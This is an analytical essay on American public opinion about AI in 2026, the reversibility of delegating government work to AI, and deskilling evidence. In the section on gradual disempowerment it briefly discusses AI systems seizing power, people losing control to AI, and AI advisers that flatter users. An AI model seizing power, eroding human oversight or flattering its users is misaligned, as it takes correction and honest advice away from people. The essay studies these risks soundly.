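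The errors may also not be symmetrical, for two reasons. Officials know what a secret programme does and the public doesn't, so the public's suspicion may be reasonable even if its fears are wrong in detail. And governments can restore a security measure quickly after an attack (Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks), but unjustified surveillance can run for years before anyone finds out.

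Vermeule's general point holds despite these objections, because a measure's benefits can be as hard to see as its harms. Michelle Kendall and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app*, estimated that the app prevented about 9,600 deaths in England and Wales in its first year. Nobody could know that the app had saved their life, though everyone who had to stay at home because of it noticed. Users who deleted the app in July 2021 may have made a mistake, even if their irritation was understandable.

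Rejecting the exam model was reasonable, since it could deny a student a grade because of how earlier pupils at the same school had done, but the reversal caused problems too. The share of A level entries across the UK that received an A or A* rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to more than 38 per cent, and universities had to find room for thousands of extra students. The Office for Statistics Regulation worried in *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* that fear of another backlash would discourage public bodies from using statistical models at all. In January 2021, when Williamson cancelled exams for a second year, he promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms". That summer the share of top grades reached almost 45 per cent, and results took two more years to return to roughly their old level.

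## Is the public reacting against AI, and against AI delegation in particular?

English students in 2020 turned against one formula that had lowered their grades. Americans in 2026 are uneasy about AI in general, but they have acted mostly against data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. In healthcare, at least, they seem willing to let AI do a good deal of work as long as a person checks it.

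### Four kinds of opposition

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 US citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Only 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, while 42 per cent expected a negative one. Sixty-five per cent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, and 8 per cent said it had done "too much".

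Dislike of AI looks more common when pollsters don't offer a middle answer. About a third of the Annenberg sample expected AI's effects to be equally positive and negative. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which almost everyone called AI either good or bad for society, and 57 per cent called it bad.

Many people who like AI also want more regulation. Of those in the Annenberg survey who expected AI to have a very positive effect, 43 per cent thought the government had done too little. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 34 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, so more than half of these optimists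 must have supported the standards.

Opposition to data centres has little to do with how people feel about AI. In a second Annenberg survey, of 1,320 people in June and July, 61 per cent opposed new data centres in their area. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that the figure was 60 per cent among heavy users of AI and 64 per cent among people who had not used it in the past month. Mentioning AI in the question also makes little difference. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, based on an April survey of 2,702 voters, found 35 per cent support for building data centres nationally when the question mentioned AI and 37 per cent when it didn't.

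Other pollsters get different levels of opposition to local data centres. Opposition was 57 per cent in a June Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Volcovici and Lange, and about 70 per cent in a May Gallup poll reported by Jones (2026) in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. The answer options may explain much of the difference, since a quarter of Annenberg's summer sample said they neither supported nor opposed a local data centre. Only surveys that repeat the same question can show whether opinion has changed.

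The evidence is thinnest on AI making decisions about people. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults. People were generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks but largely didn't want it to work without human oversight. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims, perhaps because it could deny their claims. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 per cent were comfortable.

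AI in government offices seems to worry people less than AI in most other areas, though more than AI in medical research. In Annenberg's summer survey, people who expected AI to make government services less effective outnumbered those who expected AI to improve them by only 7 points. The gap was 46 points for jobs and 63 for privacy. But these answers are about effectiveness, and people might respond quite differently if asked whether an AI system should decide who gets a benefit.

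### Is the reaction thermostatic?

The thermostatic model can apply to AI in two ways. In the first, P is the amount of AI that companies and governments have put into use, and P* is the amount people want. Asking people whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly then roughly measures R. The AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults this question in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said too fast and 8 per cent said too slow, a net score of −56.

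P could also be the amount of regulation. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of people who said there was too little regulation exceeded the share who said there was too much by 57 percentage points in the spring and 60 in the summer. People therefore want slower AI and more regulation.

The thermostatic model describes how R changes after P changes, so a large gap between P and P* doesn't show that opinion is thermostatic. The table shows surveys that repeated a question, including a series from Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and another from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

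| View | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) | Park |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
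| Want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) | Navigator Research |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (voters only) | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December 2025) | 65% (April 2026) | Change Research |

The first row initially looks thermostatic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and concern rose 14 points between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys. It has hardly moved since, although AI use has grown a lot. The share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2026, though Pew changed the wording of that question slightly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). If P* had stayed the same, people should have become steadily more negative as P rose. Perhaps P* rose too, as people found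 uses for AI, or perhaps the concern question measures a general feeling about AI rather than a wish for less of it.

Other surveys suggest that dislike kept growing after 2023. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cites YouGov polls in which negative views rose from 34 per cent to just over 50 per cent in three years. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that AI's favourability fell sharply between December 2025 and September 2026. But Quinnipiac found little change between March and September, and Annenberg found none between spring and summer. It is therefore unclear whether dislike of AI is still growing among Americans as a whole.

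Under the thermostatic model, federal deregulation should have raised demand for regulation. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) notes that President Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, which had limited how federal agencies used it. The repeal came in January 2025, before any of the regulation series in the table began, so those series can't show how opinion responded to it. Navigator's six-point rise is in the direction the model predicts. But AI also became much more powerful in those ten months, which may have raised the amount of regulation people want, as hostility towards the Soviet Union once raised the amount of defence spending they wanted.

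Opinion outside the United States suggests that the spread of AI does not by itself cause a backlash. Axios cites Stanford data showing that the share of people worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. A Pew survey of 37 countries found that concern was growing in some places and was most widespread in high-income countries (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

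Data centres fit the model best. Change Research's survey asks about new construction, an addition to P, so people can move from support to opposition without changing their minds about how many data centres the country should have. In March 2025, 51 per cent of voters surveyed supported building them locally. Over the next year companies built many more, the projects drew public hearings and news coverage, and support fell by half.

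Some of that early support was probably weak, because most voters had heard little or nothing about local projects at the time. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) cites a Pew poll in which people near an existing or planned data centre held much the same views as everyone else. People may instead be reacting to news coverage and electricity prices. In a December 2025 Change Research poll, 65 per cent of voters said they were very concerned about how data centres would affect energy prices.

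### Party cues

American voters get less guidance from their parties on AI than on most issues. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Annenberg's spring survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump as president in eight policy areas. Democrats and Republicans disagreed least about AI regulation, but their answers still differed by 65 points.

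Democrats are starting to become more worried about AI than Republicans. The Pew analysis *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) found that Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI, but that the two groups were level in June 2025, five months into Trump's second term. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

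Democrats and Republicans have also switched places on whether they trust the government to regulate AI. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats between 2024 and 2026, and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans.

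This is roughly what the implied thermostatic model would predict, since people infer government policy from which party is in power. The pattern may also help explain why Pew's national figure has stayed flat, because rising concern among Democrats can offset falling concern among Republicans. But confidence in a government is different from a preference about policy, and Democrats may simply have noticed that the Trump administration opposes most AI regulation.

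The parties are dividing over data centres too. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a poll in which 53 per cent of Harris voters and 33 per cent of Trump voters opposed building one within three miles of their home. Opposition had grown faster among Democrats, so data centres could become an ordinary partisan issue.

### Using AI while disliking it

About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, yet more expect AI to harm society than to help it. Part of the explanation is that people are more likely to expect harm to society than to themselves. In Pew's February survey, 40 per cent expected a negative effect on society and 31 per cent expected one on themselves. In ABC's October poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 49 per cent called it bad for themselves.

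These views can be consistent if the user gets the benefit and everyone shares the harm. Suppose that 100 people each gain 10 from using AI, and that each user costs every member of the group 0.15, for example through lost jobs or fake news. Using AI leaves any one person better off:

10 − 0.15 = 9.85

But if all 100 use it, each of them ends up worse off than if nobody did:

10 − (100 × 0.15) = −5

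Rising use of AI doesn't prove that people want more of it, because everyone could use it while wishing that nobody did. An employee whose colleagues all use AI may have little choice about using it.

People who use AI a lot are less pessimistic about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. The gap remained after allowing for age, party, education and other differences. Using AI may make people more positive about it, in which case dislike could soften as AI spreads, or people who are already positive may use it more. But young adults use chatbots more than older people do and are more likely to expect AI to harm society, so use isn't the only influence.

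Experience of chatbots may be a poor guide to how people would react to AI delegation, because someone who dislikes a chatbot can close it but can't opt out of a government system that decides their benefit claim.

### The November 2026 election

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

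Towns with organised opponents are the most likely to hold a vote, so the results don't mean that data centres would lose 98 per cent of votes everywhere. Still, this is the clearest case of public opinion changing AI policy, because opinion shifted in surveys first and the voters made the decision themselves.

Local opposition was stopping projects long before the election. Axios reports a record number of cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, and the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) values stalled or blocked projects at more than $100 billion. New York and Texas also paused permits for large data centres. Texas had a Republican governor at the time, so its pause may reflect an incumbent adapting to opinion.

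The wider election, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, can be read in two ways. One is that AI helped to decide some races. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, points to Texas, where Democrats campaigned against data centres for offices at every level. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, had called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which could cost about $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had demanded a moratorium on them. The new agriculture commissioner, who supports communities fighting data centres, is the first Democrat to win that office in 40 years.

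The other reading is that AI decided few contests beyond some local races and ballot measures. The AI policy publication Transformer took this view in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), and Navigator's October poll supports it. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress had tripled since December, but only to 21 per cent, while 61 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living. Voters who trusted neither party on AI also had little reason to switch parties because of it.

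The second reading is probably closer to the truth nationally. Democrats did well in many places in 2026, so winning in Texas doesn't show that data centres were the reason. But the two readings overlap, because opposition to data centres is partly about the cost of living. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters blamed the same people for closing schools and for giving billions to data centres.

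### State laws and federal resistance

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, including disclosure rules, safety testing requirements and moratoriums on data centres. Most bills fail, but some important ones have passed. California now requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of these companies.

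These laws match what most people tell pollsters, but that doesn't show that public opinion caused them. Legislators may have listened to safety researchers, or acted because Congress had not. The laws apply to companies that build the most powerful models, not to officials who use AI to make decisions, so a state could enforce all of them strictly and still let an AI system decide benefit claims.

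The federal government has mostly moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 Congress considered blocking enforcement of state AI rules for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. In March 2026 the White House again proposed overriding state rules, along with some measures to protect children. The administration has also told agencies to speed up permits for AI infrastructure. In September Trump met technology executives and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

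Public opinion has therefore had the most effect where voters could decide directly or where a local official could refuse a permit. That may change when the new Congress meets in January. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, said after the election that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". But Trump can still veto legislation.

### Maven in the war on Iran

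The closest case of AI delegation in an emergency is military. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images and other intelligence to help officers find targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. McGuire quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, as saying that AI had reduced the time needed to identify targets, turning "hours and sometimes even days into seconds".

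A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That rate shows how much checking a requirement for human approval would involve. Many teams would have worked at the same time, so we can't infer from it how long anyone spent checking each target.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

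These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. If the intelligence was out of date, the software could have worked as designed and still helped officers act on the mistake faster. A person who approved the target using the same outdated information might not have noticed anything wrong.

Eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. But Maven already meets that demand on paper if a person approves every strike. To get more protection, the public would have to ask for something more specific, such as a minimum review time or a fresh check of the intelligence.

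None of the polls described here asked about using AI to choose military targets, so they can't show whether the war changed opinion on it. It is unclear whether Congress or the Pentagon has restricted its use since the strike. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons rather than software that only suggests targets.

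The public may react less strongly to Maven than to data centres because the system is technical and much of the evidence is secret. The war may also have made Americans want more military AI, and McGuire argues that they will not accept losing their technological advantage. The families in Minab have the strongest reason to object, but they can't vote in American elections.

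## Would a backlash come before AI delegation became hard to undo?

A backlash would probably come in time to reverse delegation to an AI system if people can see the system, one office controls it, and staff can still do its work themselves. It would probably come too late if people can't see the system, or if an organisation has built its daily work around it before anyone objects. These judgements rest mostly on the historical cases, because we have little direct evidence on how fast organisations lose the ability to work without AI.

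### The case for correcting problems as they appear

Tom Davidson, who studies risks from AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that slow problems are easier to fix than sudden ones. If AI systems, or a small group using them, tried to seize power, it might be too late to respond by the time the danger was obvious. If people lose influence gradually, they can study the process as it unfolds and use powerful AI to respond much better than they could today. In the extreme case, where everyone is losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. Davidson, who calls these notes "very rough", concludes that work on gradual disempowerment can mostly wait.

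Davidson also denies that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI system that reliably served their interests might decide many things better, in which case the backlash would be a mistake.

The argument depends on people having truthful AI advisers and listening to them. Davidson describes how this could fail. People might prefer assistants that flatter them, companies might stop offering candid ones because they make the companies look bad, and the few people who heeded the warnings might persuade nobody else. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

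The thermostatic model also needs ordinary voters to be able to correct mistakes. Davidson doubts that everyone could lose power, because a fairly small number of people control the leading states and AI companies, and they would act to protect themselves. But Davidson accepts that states may lose their reason to serve citizens whose labour they no longer need, which would leave power with owners, executives and officials. Those people could still fix a mistake that hurt them, but Davidson largely agrees with the people the post criticises that ordinary voters might lose that ability.

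### The case that correction would come too late

The opposing argument rests on the claim that economies and states serve people mostly because people are useful to them. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a post by one of the researchers who proposed the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, restates this claim.

Kulveit and colleagues apply this argument to governments, which need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and armed forces. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. Their closest precedent for a government without these needs is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can keep elites and the army loyal without depending on taxpayers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. Elections could continue, but ignoring voters would do the government less harm than it does now, and automated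 surveillance could help the police stop protests before they grew.

This argument relies on an analogy that has exceptions, such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The argument also requires AI to replace most human labour, but Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. A backlash in the next few years would therefore probably reach governments that still depended on workers and taxpayers.

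Skills could start to disappear sooner than that. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in training once they think AI will take over a task. Trained people could then become scarce before AI was doing the work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. A backlash might interrupt it, for example by blocking enough data centres. But that would have to happen in many countries at once, and AI has kept improving quickly while American towns have been voting against construction.

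Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about whether the people formally in charge would stay in charge. In a reply under Davidson's post, Kulveit pointed out that the British government still does many things in the name of a king who has little say in them. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power subtly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British monarchs gave way partly to avoid the same fate. This history is accurate and suggests that people who are losing a great deal of power tend to notice and fight back, but the kings still lost theirs.

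Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to put dates on the process. Crises draw money and attention away from long-term work, and institutions come to see human judgement as a slow and expensive step. Each time they skip it, their staff get worse at it, which makes it more tempting to skip. Eventually people keep their votes and their formal authority, but nobody has the expertise to challenge what the AI recommends. In Sahoo's main equation, C is the human capacity to contest AI decisions and D is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation:

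C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09)

The figure of 0.09 applies only when people leave their capacity unused. If AI makes every decision, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year. Sahoo finds that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years under other assumptions.

These dates deserve little weight. Every term in the equation reduces capacity and none rebuilds it, so Sahoo has assumed, not shown, that capacity declines as long as delegation continues. The evidence for the rates is also poor. One work that Sahoo cites for skills fading by 10 to 20 per cent a month is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. To show that institutions lose capacity after a crisis, Sahoo says that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 and that this was about 86 per cent of all federal spending, but the federal government spent about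 $2.7 trillion that year. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would matter a great deal if organisations lose capacity at anything like these rates.

### How long is the window?

The reversal lag has four stages: people notice the system and what it does, opinion turns against it, officials decide to withdraw it, and somebody else takes over the work. In the historical cases, most of the delay came at very different stages. The table combines the change in opinion and the official decision because the dates seldom separate them.

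| Case | Noticing | Opinion change and decision | Replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam model | 5 months | 4 days | Days | 5 months |
| Total Information Awareness | 10 months | 10 months | None needed | 1 year 8 months |
| US price control | None | 4 years 9 months | None needed | 4 years 9 months |
| US telephone records (from Snowden's disclosure) | 11 years 8 months | 2 years | 5 months | 14 years 1 month |
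| NHS data platform | 3 months | 6 years 5 months so far | Not started | 6 years 8 months so far |

The telephone programme had already run for more than four-fifths of its lifespan when Snowden proved that it existed. The public knew about the NHS platform within months, but ministers have kept it because moving the work elsewhere would take so long.

How much delay an organisation can afford depends on its fallback capacity. Suppose that this capacity shrinks continuously at a rate r once AI takes over a task, and that the organisation needs a share m of its original capacity to start doing the task again. After t years it has e^(−rt) of its capacity left, which falls to m when:

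t = ln(1/m) / r

If r is 20 per cent a year and the organisation needs half its capacity, the window is ln 2 / 0.2, or about 3.5 years. All of these values are illustrative, and changing them makes a great difference:

| Decay rate | Needs 25% of capacity | Needs 50% | Needs 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 27.7 years | 13.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 10% a year | 13.9 years | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |
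| 20% a year | 6.9 years | 3.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 40% a year | 3.5 years | 1.7 years | 0.7 years |

With a window of 3.5 years, a reversal as quick as that of the exam model or Total Information Awareness would come in time, but one as slow as the end of price control would not. Policy ordinarily moves towards public opinion even more slowly. Caughey and Warshaw estimate that half the effect of opinion on policy takes about ten years to appear, which fits within only three of the table's twelve windows.

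Price control ended just 15 months after the war, but AI delegation would start becoming harder to undo during the emergency itself. People would begin to lose the capacity to do the work without AI as soon as they stopped doing it, while the public often doesn't turn against an emergency measure until the emergency has passed. In a long war or pandemic, delegation could become hard to undo before the backlash began.

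A reversal is still possible after the window closes, but it is slower and more expensive. The organisation can hire and train people, borrow them from elsewhere or bring back retired staff. The window matters a lot for work that takes a decade to learn, but hardly at all if training takes a few months, as it might for simple clerical work.

The formula also assumes that capacity fades gradually. By the example's standard, an office that lays off half its staff when it brings in AI has no window, even if the remaining staff keep their skills.

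### Do people lose skills when AI takes over?

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines skill loss as the difference between how well people decide without AI after using it for a while and how well they would have decided if they had never used it. Nobody can observe the same person in both situations, so most studies compare people before and after they use AI, which is less reliable because other things change too. The paper calls the evidence "nascent".

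The best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors did worse at unassisted examinations after they began using AI routinely. The share of these examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

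*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out why critics doubt this result. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination also did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

A newer trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one 5-millimetre or larger polyp (a growth on the bowel wall).

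| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. This is the stronger study because the researchers planned it in advance and took the AI away from every doctor, but it doesn't settle the question. The margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. They also did only about 180 examinations each with AI, over a matter of months, so the trial can't show the effects of several years of use.

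Laboratory studies more often find a loss, though mostly among people who are still learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solving logic puzzles could ask a simulated AI for help. Once the help was gone, those who had asked did worse than those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which would explain part of the difference. How much people kept reasoning for themselves predicted their later performance better than how often they asked. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises an OECD review that found a similar pattern. In several studies, people performed better with generative AI, but when they lost access they had no advantage and sometimes did worse.

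AI delegation may reduce fallback capacity more by keeping beginners from learning skills than by letting experts' skills fade. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, observes that when skilled people get worse, assessments show the decline, and the remedy is simple in principle because they can resume practising. That doesn't help someone who never had the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. An organisation could maintain its experienced staff's skills and still lose capacity as they retired, if newer staff had never learned those skills.

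None of these studies measures how fast a whole organisation loses capacity, so they can't confirm or refute the 20 per cent in the example. The trial by Pedersen and colleagues suggests that experts lose little in the first few months.

### What would make AI harder to reverse than rationing?

People noticed rationing whenever they shopped. But someone who claims a benefit may never learn that an AI system assessed the claim, and officials can start using a chatbot without announcing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control in the armed forces might go undetected until people had already given up their authority. If an officer still signs every decision, the records will look the same whether or not the officer thinks about each one.

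A government that rents its AI from a company also depends on that company to keep the service running and to let the government leave. The NHS's contract with Palantir shows how this dependence makes a system take longer to replace, even when the customer owns its data.

Rivalry could keep the public from turning against AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence and administration to fall behind states that hand more of this work to AI, and companies to face the same pressure from competitors. Wars end, and in the defence equation the public reacts once the threat has gone. Competition with another country over AI may not end, so the public's preferred level of delegation could stay high for decades. Governments could agree to limit delegation, but each would need to check that the others were complying, which is hard to do with software.

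AI can also be worth keeping. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women who had breast scans. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The trial did not measure deaths, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection. Still, if a health service shrank its radiology department to match the lower workload, going back would mean almost 80 per cent more reading (1 / 0.56 is about 1.79) and about 140 fewer cancers found for every 100,000 women scanned. Few voters would ask for that, so the public may never turn against the systems that are hardest to replace. This is a serious problem only if one of those systems later fails.

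### Could AI talk people out of a backlash?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of people, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. Its advantage came from producing more information more quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. AI also raised about three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

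The owner of an AI system could use this ability to prevent a backlash, but the system's opponents could use it too, so it might speed up a reversal as easily as delay one. It also reaches only people willing to have the conversation, and they may be more suspicious of AI when the subject is AI itself.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a small amount of teaching about AI makes people less easily persuaded by it. That would help people resist a campaign to defend a bad system, but it might also make them dismiss accurate information about a good one.

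### Keeping delegation reversible

Governments could shorten the delay before a backlash or lengthen the period in which AI delegation is still easy to undo. Some historical evidence supports sunset dates, and experimental evidence suggests that practice matters, but the case for public registers rests mostly on reasoning.

A sunset date forces a decision even if the public has lost interest. For AI it also has to leave time to replace the system:

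Latest decision date = window − replacement time

If the window is 3.5 years and finding a new supplier takes 18 months, as the NHS expects, officials would have to decide within two years of adoption. If capacity decayed twice as fast, they would have to decide within about three months. Many contracts run for longer than that. Sunset dates worked for most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers and for the telephone programme, but the NHS contract shows that an expiry date is a weak threat when everyone knows the work can't stop. Suppliers on short contracts will also probably charge more and invest less, since they may lose the work in two years.

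A public register listing the AI systems that government uses, what each one is used to decide and who is responsible for it would shorten the noticing stage. If the public had known about the telephone programme from the start, and the later stages had taken just as long, the programme would have ended in under two and a half years. But intelligence agencies would be the first to win an exemption, so a register would be least useful for the systems that most need disclosure. Officials would also have to keep the entries up to date, and somebody outside government would have to read them.

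Sahoo argues, more harshly, that formal ways to contest AI decisions can make things worse. People see that their objections go on record and assume somebody is weighing them, so institutions feel free to delegate more. In Sahoo's model, such registers and similar measures delay the irreversible loss to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. Those figures have the same weaknesses as the rest of the model, but the worry is reasonable, because a register is only useful if someone has the power to act on what it reveals.

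Keeping staff who can do the work is a direct way to preserve the time in which a backlash could still reverse delegation, but it is expensive. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), keeping a worker engaged when they perform below the AI's standard lowers output now but builds skill for later. An agency that kept half its old staff as a reserve would also give up half the wage savings it had hoped for.

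Regular practice could be cheaper. Suppose that practice restores missing capacity at a rate g each year. With C as the share of the original capacity that remains:

dC/dt = −rC + g(1 − C)

Capacity then settles at g / (g + r) instead of falling to zero. If r and g are both 20 per cent a year, capacity never drops below half, and the 3.5-year window stays open indefinitely. With half as much practice (g = 10 per cent), capacity settles at a third and drops below half after 4.6 years, which extends the window by little more than a year. Sahoo's equation has no term for practice, and if one is added, collapse is no longer inevitable. The numbers are again illustrative.

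Judging by the breast-screening trial, if a programme that scans 100,000 women a year read 10 per cent of the scans without AI to keep staff in practice, it would do about 8 per cent more reading than with AI throughout and find about 14 fewer cancers. A hospital could avoid missing those cancers by having staff practise on old scans with known results, much as airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators. That would preserve their skill at reading scans, but the hospital might still be unable to get through a full day's work without AI. It could test this only by switching the AI off for a day.

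The design of the AI can also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) finds that giving people feedback on how they use an AI assistant can reduce how much of their thinking they hand over to it. It also reports earlier evidence that assistants which guide users instead of giving them the answer can prevent a loss of performance, though people using them did no better than people working without AI. Such assistants are slower to use, so an agency that adopts AI in an emergency because it is short of time will be tempted to turn those features off.
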